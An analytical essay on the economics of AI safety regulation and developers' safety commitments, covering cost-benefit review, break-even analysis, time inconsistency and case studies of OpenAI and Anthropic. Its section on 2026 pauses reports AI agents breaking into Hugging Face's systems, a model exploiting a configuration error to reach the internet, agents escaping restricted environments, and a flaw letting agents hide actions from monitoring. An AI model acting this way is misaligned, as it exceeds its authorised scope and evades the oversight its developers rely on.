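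Fixing a failure in tests is not enough to prevent harm. Suppose a fix removes 90 percent of a failure in tests, half of that improvement carries over to ordinary use, and the failure is involved in a fifth of the ways the model could cause a disaster. The fix then lowers the risk by 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 9 percent. Only the first number comes from the tests. The effect would be smaller still if another safeguard would have caught the failure anyway, and zero if the developer never used the fix. The third number is the hardest to estimate, because researchers can target only the failures they already know about.

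### How the White House reviews federal rules

American federal agencies must submit major rules, with an analysis of costs and benefits, to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a White House office. OIRA can ask for changes before the agency publishes a proposal for public comment, and it also reviews the final version. Opponents can then sue. In principle, this process should catch errors like the ones in California's cybercrime forecast.

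Cost-benefit analyses of regulations range from hundreds of pages of modelling to a few pages of general discussion, and agencies sometimes write them after deciding what to do. Robert Hahn and Paul Tetlock concluded in 2008 that economic analysis had had little effect on regulation. Jerry Ellig and colleagues reached a similar view in 2012. They thought analysis rarely if ever determined a decision, though it occasionally changed something important and more often changed details. Estimates of paperwork are no better. Rinehart cites a 2018 review of 200 of them by the US Government Accountability Office, which found that 76 never converted hours into dollars and that one estimate was too low by as much as $270 million.

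Agencies withdraw about 6 percent of rules during OIRA's review, and OIRA sends back fewer than 1 percent. These figures understate OIRA's influence, because an agency that expects trouble may weaken a rule or never propose it. OIRA's economists have more effect on narrow technical rules, where they can use numbers to show that a limit is too strict or too lax. They would have little to calculate if a rule told AI developers to reduce "unreasonable risk," but much more if it set the number of hours of testing required before release.

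Courts rarely examine agencies' estimates closely. Judges can strike down a rule as "arbitrary and capricious", but they usually ask only whether the agency gave reasons for its assumptions. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. The decision did not address economic analysis, though it may make judges less trusting of agencies in general.

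In early 2025, President Trump lowered the threshold for the fullest analysis from $200 million a year back to $100 million by revoking the 2023 order that had raised it. In February he also extended OIRA's review to agencies that had been independent of it, such as the Federal Trade Commission. Both changes should mean that more AI rules get an economic review.

His order of 31 January 2025 works against new rules more directly. It told agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal whenever they proposed a new one, and to keep the total cost of that year's new rules, net of repeals, well below zero. This budget counts only costs, so an AI rule that returned $50 for every dollar it cost would still count against it. The order's exemption for national security rules could matter a great deal for the testing of advanced models.

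The same order restored the 2003 analysis guidance, replacing the 2023 version. The main discount rate in the 2023 guidance was 2 percent, at which $1 million of benefit in fifty years is worth about $372,000 today. The 2003 guidance uses 3 and 7 percent, and at 7 percent the same benefit is worth less than a tenth of that amount. The change makes safety rules whose benefits arrive slowly look far less valuable.

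### Break-even analysis

When analysts know the cost of a measure but not its benefit, they can calculate how large the benefit must be to justify the cost. If $C$ is the cost and $V$ is the value of preventing one harm, the measure has to prevent at least $C/V$ harms.

California could have done this for its automated-decision rules, which the agency expects to cost $448 million over ten years. Suppose that a wrongful rejection for a job, a loan or a flat costs the person $5,000. The rules would then have to prevent

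$$\frac{\$448 \text{ million}}{\$5{,}000} \approx 90{,}000$$

wrongful rejections, or about 9,000 a year. That is roughly one for every 4,300 Californians. Legislators may not know the true number, but they can judge whether one in 4,300 is plausible by looking at complaints, lawsuits and audits of hiring software. They can also see how much the answer depends on the inputs. If Rinehart is right that the work takes twice as many hours, the rules have to prevent about 18,000 a year.

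Break-even analysis is of little help when the break-even point falls in the middle of the plausible range. If the rules might prevent anywhere from 1,000 to 50,000 wrongful rejections a year, knowing that they must prevent 9,000 to break even doesn't show whether they are worth adopting. And if two safety programmes both clear their thresholds but the funder can afford only one, the funder still has to estimate which will do more.

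Break-even analysis fails most seriously when the stakes are enormous. At $10 million per life, a rule costing $5 billion breaks even if it lowers the chance of all 340 million Americans dying by 1 in 680,000. Nobody can tell whether a rule does that, so advocates could claim it for almost any proposal, including one that makes things worse, for example by driving developers to a country with weaker security. When the threshold is that small, analysts should first ask whether they are confident that the measure lowers the risk at all, because without that confidence, clearing the threshold doesn't show that the rule is worth its cost.

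### Paying to learn first

Regulators can buy information before they decide, as a funder does by paying for a trial of a speculative option. Suppose a safety requirement would cost $400 million and has a 30 percent chance of preventing $1 billion of harm, but otherwise does nothing. Its expected benefit is $300 million, less than its cost, so on current knowledge a regulator should not adopt it.

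A study that revealed for certain whether the requirement works would change that. In the 30 percent of cases with good news, the regulator would adopt it and gain $600 million, so the study is worth up to 0.3 × $600 million, or $180 million. Real studies make mistakes. If a study gives the right answer 80 percent of the time, it correctly reports success in 24 percent of cases and wrongly reports it in 14 percent. The regulator adopts the requirement in both, so the study is worth

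$$0.24 \times \$1{,}000 \text{ million} - 0.38 \times \$400 \text{ million} = \$88 \text{ million}$$

A study that is right only 60 percent of the time is worth nothing, because the regulator would reject the requirement even after a favourable result. The chance that the requirement works would then be only 39 percent, for an expected benefit of $391 million. Accuracy has to exceed about 61 percent for a study to have any value. This is a good reason to spend more on one careful evaluation than on several weak ones that share the same flaw.

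The calculation doesn't help an agency that makes its decision before writing its analysis. It also misleads if the harm could occur during the study, unless the analyst subtracts that loss. And it needs a starting probability. If the requirement had a 5 percent chance of working instead of 30 percent, the study with 80 percent accuracy would be worthless too. People who can't agree on a starting probability can still calculate the value for several, but if the results range from zero to $88 million, they still have to choose without reliable probabilities.

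In California, the deadline for a firm's first audit depends on its revenue, so some firms will have completed audits a year or two before others of nearly the same size. If the agency recorded breaches at firms just above and just below each revenue line, it could estimate how much the audits prevent and replace the 12.6 percent from IBM's survey. Serious breaches may be too rare to give a clear answer in two years, and audited firms may detect more of them, which would make audits look harmful at first. Even so, the data would cost very little compared with the $3.4 billion that the agency expects firms to spend on audits over ten years.

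## Whether safety commitments survive being repriced

New evidence about costs and benefits is useful only to someone willing to change course. Suppose a developer has promised to test every model for a month before release, then learns that its testers find nothing after the first week. Keeping the promise would waste three weeks of the testers' time on each model. People who want to reassess safety commitments at every decision are thinking of cases like this.

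People who refuse are thinking of the same developer a year later, when a rival is about to release a better model and those three weeks are worth $500 million in sales. The later weeks of testing may now be turning up serious flaws, but managers have a strong incentive to believe they aren't. A developer that reopens the question whenever costs change will drop the promise when it is most expensive to keep. Fierce competition also tends to make safety work expensive at the same time as it makes development more dangerous. Kelman's worry that pricing a commitment leaves it open to reconsideration is a version of this argument.

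### The economic case for binding rules

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that a government that makes the best available choice at every moment can end up with worse results than one that follows a fixed rule. In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to live on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't build dams there. But once people have built houses, protecting them is worth the cost, so the government builds the dams. People who foresee this will build the houses despite the announcement. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, because the plan that is best in advance stops being best when the time comes to carry it out, even if nothing unexpected has happened.

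A safety promise can have the same problem if other people act on it. Suppose a developer promises to pause in the second of two periods if its model is dangerous and its safeguards aren't ready. If people believe the promise, it brings 30 units of benefit in the first period, because careful researchers join the company and other developers match its precautions. A rival has a 50 percent chance of catching up by the second period. The invented figures below are for the case where the safeguards are late, and they include the public's safety as well as the developer's profits.

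| Second period | Harm avoided by pausing | Cost of pausing | Net value of pausing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival still behind | 25 | 10 | +15 |
| Rival has caught up | 15 | 40 | −25 |

Once the rival has caught up, a pause prevents less harm, because the rival releases a dangerous model anyway. It also costs more, because customers leave. Seen from the start, a promise to pause in both cases is worth

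$$30 + 0.5 \times 15 - 0.5 \times 25 = 25$$

units. Making no promise and pausing only when it pays is worth 0.5 × 15 = 7.5. The promise is clearly the better plan. But if the rival does catch up, the developer has already collected the 30 units, and pausing would now lose 25. A developer that recalculates at that point will go ahead.

Researchers and rivals can do this arithmetic too. If they expect the developer to break its promise, fewer researchers will join and fewer rivals will match its precautions, so the first-period benefit might fall from 30 units to 12. The total is then 12 + 7.5 = 19.5, which leaves the developer 5.5 units worse off because it was free to change its mind. It would gain by signing a contract with a 30-unit penalty for breaking the promise. Since pausing would lose it only 25 units, it would choose to pause and never incur the penalty.

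The developer could also admit from the start that it won't pause if a rival catches up. This is better than the unconditional promise if the first-period benefit stays above 17.5 units. So people who disagree about escape clauses may disagree about how much of a promise's value depends on the hardest case, or about what counts as new information. In the example, the developer knew the odds all along, so it learned nothing from the rival's arrival that should have changed the plan. Learning that the tests are useless is different, because nobody would have made the promise knowing that.

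### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

The developers' record is short. The table lists the main cases, in which "framework" means OpenAI's 2025 rules for dangerous models.

| Case | Earlier promise | Cost of keeping it | What the developer did | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023–24 | A fifth of its existing computing power for alignment | Chips for products and other research | Gave the team far less, according to former insiders | None |
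| Anthropic, February 2026 | To pause if safeguards fell behind | Unknown, since the pause wasn't yet due | Removed the promise | Pausing alone could make the world less safe |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Framework | Two weeks of some training, plus later delays | Paused | Security and containment |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Framework | 11 days of frontier training | Paused | Containment |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Framework | Sales from a planned October release | Shelved the release | Behaviour in safety tests |

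In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI pledged to spend four years using 20 percent of the computing power it had "secured to date" on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, would lead a new team to do this. The pledge was smaller than it sounds because it didn't cover computing power that OpenAI acquired later. If capacity doubled every year, a fifth of the first year's capacity would be only 2.5 percent of the fourth year's.

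OpenAI disbanded the team after about ten months. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work, who said it never got close to 20 percent. The team received a share of the ordinary computing budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Managers routinely refused its requests for more between budgets. The *New Yorker* later reported, according to Tech Brew, that the team got around 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware.

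Part of the trouble was that nobody had defined the promise. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether it meant 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or very little for three years and most of the total in the fourth. On the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing by May 2024 without technically breaking its promise. The company had also pledged the computing power to the problem and expected many teams to contribute, so it might have counted other teams' work. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. The sources were anonymous, but Leike said publicly when he resigned that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power.

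After Leike left, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman wrote that safety work had to rise to match the stakes, and they described an approach centred on testing the models under development. OpenAI didn't say that the pledge had become too expensive or offer a principle for abandoning it. The quarterly budget is more revealing than these statements. A team that must request chips every three months has to compete with the next product each time, and several of Kahn's sources thought the team lost its only effective advocate when Sutskever fell out with Altman. Managers can reprice a commitment in this way without ever deciding to drop it. OpenAI could have made that harder by defining the pledge publicly in chip-hours and reporting how many it delivered each year.

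### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's change is much better documented, because the company publishes every version of its policy. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) committed to pausing training or delaying releases whenever it became able to build stronger models before it could meet the matching safety standard. It warned that the higher standards might require research breakthroughs. In a footnote about how to measure the danger, it added that even if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that wouldn't make it acceptable for Anthropic's to do so.

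By May 2025, Anthropic had reserved the right, in a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection and posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the total risk would then be small. If it lowered its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and invest heavily in persuading the US government to regulate.

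Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 24 February, dropped the promise to pause regardless of what others do. Until then, Anthropic had set itself a risk limit by promising to keep the risk from its models below an acceptable level. It had weighed risks against benefits when it set the standards, as a legislature might, and meant to apply them without weighing again. It will now instead publish regular risk reports explaining whether it thinks its models' benefits to the world justify their risks. This is close to a cost-benefit test that the company applies to itself, although outsiders will review some of the reports.

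In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, tests couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Second, government action had been slow, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, the highest safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement. Anthropic cited a RAND report that describes the strongest standard for protecting a model from theft as "currently not possible".

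Anthropic did find a real difficulty with tests. Even a laboratory trial it supported on biological risks gave ambiguous results, partly because stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. But this is a better argument for a new trigger than for removing the pause. Whenever a model came close to a threshold, Anthropic had applied the safeguards anyway and judged the cost reasonable.

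The other two reasons look more like problems Anthropic had foreseen that were now closer. In 2023 it knew it might be unable to meet the higher standards, and it planned to pause if that happened. It later learned that governments were unlikely to make its rivals pause too. It also acted early, since by its own account the situation it feared, in which careful developers pause while careless ones continue, had not arisen. Changing the policy openly was at least more honest than defining the higher standards so loosely that it could easily meet them, an option the company considered and rejected.

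It is hard to say whether the reason was commercial or a matter of principle. Futurism reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" and that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The first remark is about the public, but the second could be about the public or the company. Firstpost relays a statement in which Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. In the two-period example, a rival's progress both raises the cost of a pause and lowers its benefit. A developer that cared only about profit and one that cared only about safety could therefore both decide against pausing when a rival catches up, and could give the same explanation.

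Anthropic's decision also damaged trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider safety commitments from any developer worthless. If they are right about the second point, the decision also made it harder for more reliable companies to convince people that they will keep their commitments.

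### The case for revisable promises

Anthropic's main argument is that a promise kept by only one developer can shift work to less careful ones. Suppose a careful developer's work creates 1 unit of risk and a careless rival would create 3 units by doing the same work. If the careful developer stops and 40 percent of its work moves to the rival, it removes 1 unit of risk and the rival adds 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so the total rises. If only 20 percent moves, the rival adds 0.6 and the pause makes everyone safer. A pause lowers the total only if

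$$\text{share of work that moves} < \frac{\text{careful developer's risk}}{\text{careless rival's risk}}$$

which here means less than a third.

The argument is sound, but the share that moves depends on how long the pause lasts. A developer that stops training can go on selling its existing models, so few customers need to leave in the first month, and rivals can't immediately get the chips to serve many more. Over two years, customers, staff and investors might all go. Anthropic adds that a developer that falls behind loses its ability to do safety research, which is another drawback of long pauses. These are reasons to limit how long one company should wait, but they don't show that it should never promise to wait. In Gan's race scenario, one of three developers could still lower the total risk by stopping, if its rivals didn't speed up.

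The ratio is also easy to misjudge, because developers usually estimate it themselves. If three companies each believe that the other two are three times as dangerous, all three will conclude that pausing is irresponsible. Each can also say, as Anthropic did in its 2025 footnote, that it adds little to the risk. Five developers that each add 2 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe together add about 10, even if none thinks its own 2 points justify a pause.

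A promise to pause if others do avoids much of this problem, and Anthropic retained two promises that depend on its competitors. Both cover models that could dramatically speed up AI research. Under the first, if Anthropic has a significant lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, but only while the lead lasts. A company four months ahead could therefore pause for less than four months. Under the second, if all competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risk, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. A single competitor that can't show this releases Anthropic from the second promise. If six competitors each had an independent 80 percent chance of meeting the condition, there would be only a 26 percent chance that all six met it.

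The company has since tightened the wording. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July, adds that the company would "strongly consider pausing" in cases the promises don't cover. If the company relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose the same risk anyway, its board and an outside trust must also approve the risk report. Executives who want to go ahead therefore can't accept that argument on their own, though the rule doesn't bind the company to a result.

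### The pauses of 2026

Several months later, developers did pause. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI later said it had held back its largest planned training run for longer, until 28 August. It also had preliminary evidence that Astra, its next model, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in its framework.

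OpenAI said that the stricter security had caused significant costs and delays to its research, without giving a total. Its new monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Help Net Security also describes a rule for alerts about likely violations of critical security boundaries. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, and they don't have to estimate what the interrupted work is worth. OpenAI seems to have recognised that an engineer with an expensive training run in progress is badly placed to weigh the costs and benefits of stopping it.

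In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. It had teams of AI agents attack its own defences, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their restricted environments and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and restarted training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports. OpenAI itself decided when the fixes were good enough. In a separate review, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches, according to The Straits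 Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may have been the most expensive decision. In late September, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release the model to the public in October because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Customers could still use GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI lost only the extra money the newer model would have earned. That could still be a lot if a rival released something better in the meantime.

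Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had also paused, stopping outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspending its riskier training environments for several weeks. It did this six months after giving up its promise to pause, which is good evidence that a developer may pause without a commitment to do so.

These decisions support the view that companies can respond sensibly to new facts, but binding promises are meant for harder cases. The danger was visible, since agents had already broken into real systems, and the pauses lasted weeks. Pausing was also both the principled choice and in the companies' interest, because a company whose agents attack strangers can expect lawsuits and angry customers. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A year's pause over a danger that only researchers can see, while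 a rival draws ahead, would be a much harder test, and no developer has faced it yet.

### Experiments on fines and sacred values

Psychologists and economists have tested whether putting a price on a duty weakens it. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. Parents had to collect their children by four o'clock. If they were late, a teacher had to wait, but the parents faced no penalty. After four weeks, six centres introduced a fine for each child whose parents came more than ten minutes late. The fine was 10 shekels, less than $3, and the monthly fee was about 1,400 shekels. The other four changed nothing.

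Late pick-ups at the six centres rose over the next few weeks to almost twice their earlier number, while there was no such rise at the other four. The centres dropped the fine in week 17, but lateness stayed at the new level for the remaining four weeks. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that the fine may have turned an obligation into a service that parents could buy. They also suggest that parents may not have known what would happen if they were often late, and learned from the fine that they faced nothing worse than paying 10 shekels.

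The second explanation applies more easily to AI developers because it doesn't require a company to feel guilt. Before February 2026, nobody knew what would happen to a leading developer that withdrew its central safety promise. Competitors have now seen Anthropic do so and stay in business. If they remember this, as the parents in Haifa remembered what they had learned, restoring the promise's wording might not make it as binding as before.

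Later researchers have mostly tested the idea in other settings. Tor Helge Holmås and colleagues (2010) studied Norwegian municipalities, which provide the care many patients need before they can leave hospital. Similar patients stayed longer in hospital where municipalities faced fines for leaving them waiting than where they didn't. This suggests that organisations can react as the parents did, though the municipalities may have differed in other ways. But in 2012 Norway began charging every municipality about 4,000 kroner a day for these delays, which then fell sharply. Samuel Bowles and Sandra Polanía-Reyes reviewed 50 experiments in 2012 and found that incentives often weakened people's moral motives, and less often strengthened them.

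The size of the payment matters too. In another experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini, pairs of Israeli school pupils collected money for charity. Some pairs were also paid a share of what they raised, with the money coming from the researchers rather than the donations. Unpaid pairs collected an average of about 239 shekels. Pairs offered 1 percent collected 154, and pairs offered 10 percent collected 219, still less than the unpaid pairs.

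In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Philip Tetlock and colleagues studied how people judge those who put a price on something sacred. In one experiment, some participants read about a hospital administrator who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or keep the money for equipment and salaries. Others read about an administrator who could save only one of two sick boys. The researchers varied what the administrator chose and how long he thought about it. Participants condemned him for keeping the money, and they also thought less of him if he saved the boy after long deliberation than if he did so at once. When he had to choose between two boys, long deliberation made them think better of him.

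Later studies found similar reactions in people other than the students usually tested in laboratories. Jeremy Ginges and colleagues (2007) asked 601 Israeli settlers and more than 1,200 Palestinians about possible peace deals. Among people who regarded the disputed issue as sacred, adding money to a deal increased anger and support for violence, whereas a symbolic concession by the other side reduced both. But views on sacred values can change with circumstances. Tetlock reported in 2003 that about 40 percent of people who opposed a market in human organs softened their view if a market was the only way to save lives and the poor were protected from exploitation.

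These findings describe how people judge a choice, not whether a company that refuses to calculate will keep its promises. But they give companies a motive to describe their choices carefully. A developer that says it dropped a safety promise for the sake of sales is trading lives for money, which people find repugnant. If it says that keeping the promise would have made the world less safe, it is choosing between two dangers, and people respect careful thought about such choices. Anthropic's argument takes this second form. The argument may be correct and sincere, but any developer would benefit from making it, so it is weak evidence of Anthropic's actual reason.

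Companies may also avoid writing their calculations down. The economist W. Kip Viscusi found in 2000 that mock jurors imposed heavier punitive damages on a company that had compared the cost of a safety improvement with the lives it would save, and that using a higher value per life didn't protect the company. A regulator that wants to see developers' estimates of risk may therefore need to protect honest analysis, or developers will make the same trade-offs without leaving a record.

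Regulators who enforce safety promises with fines should worry more about whether the fines are large enough than about how they affect people's sense of moral obligation. California's 2025 law on advanced models requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If skipping three weeks of tests is worth $500 million to a company and regulators catch half of all violations, the fine would have to exceed $1 billion to deter a company that cared only about profit. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue, which is $1.5 billion for a company that takes in $50 billion.

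Neither kind of fine stops a developer from openly weakening its safety commitments. Under the Californian law, a company may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law could therefore punish a developer that publishes a commitment in its framework and quietly fails to keep it, as OpenAI reportedly did with its computing pledge, but not one that announces a weaker commitment. Anthropic uses separate documents to comply with such laws, so it could rewrite its scaling policy without changing the framework that the law enforces.
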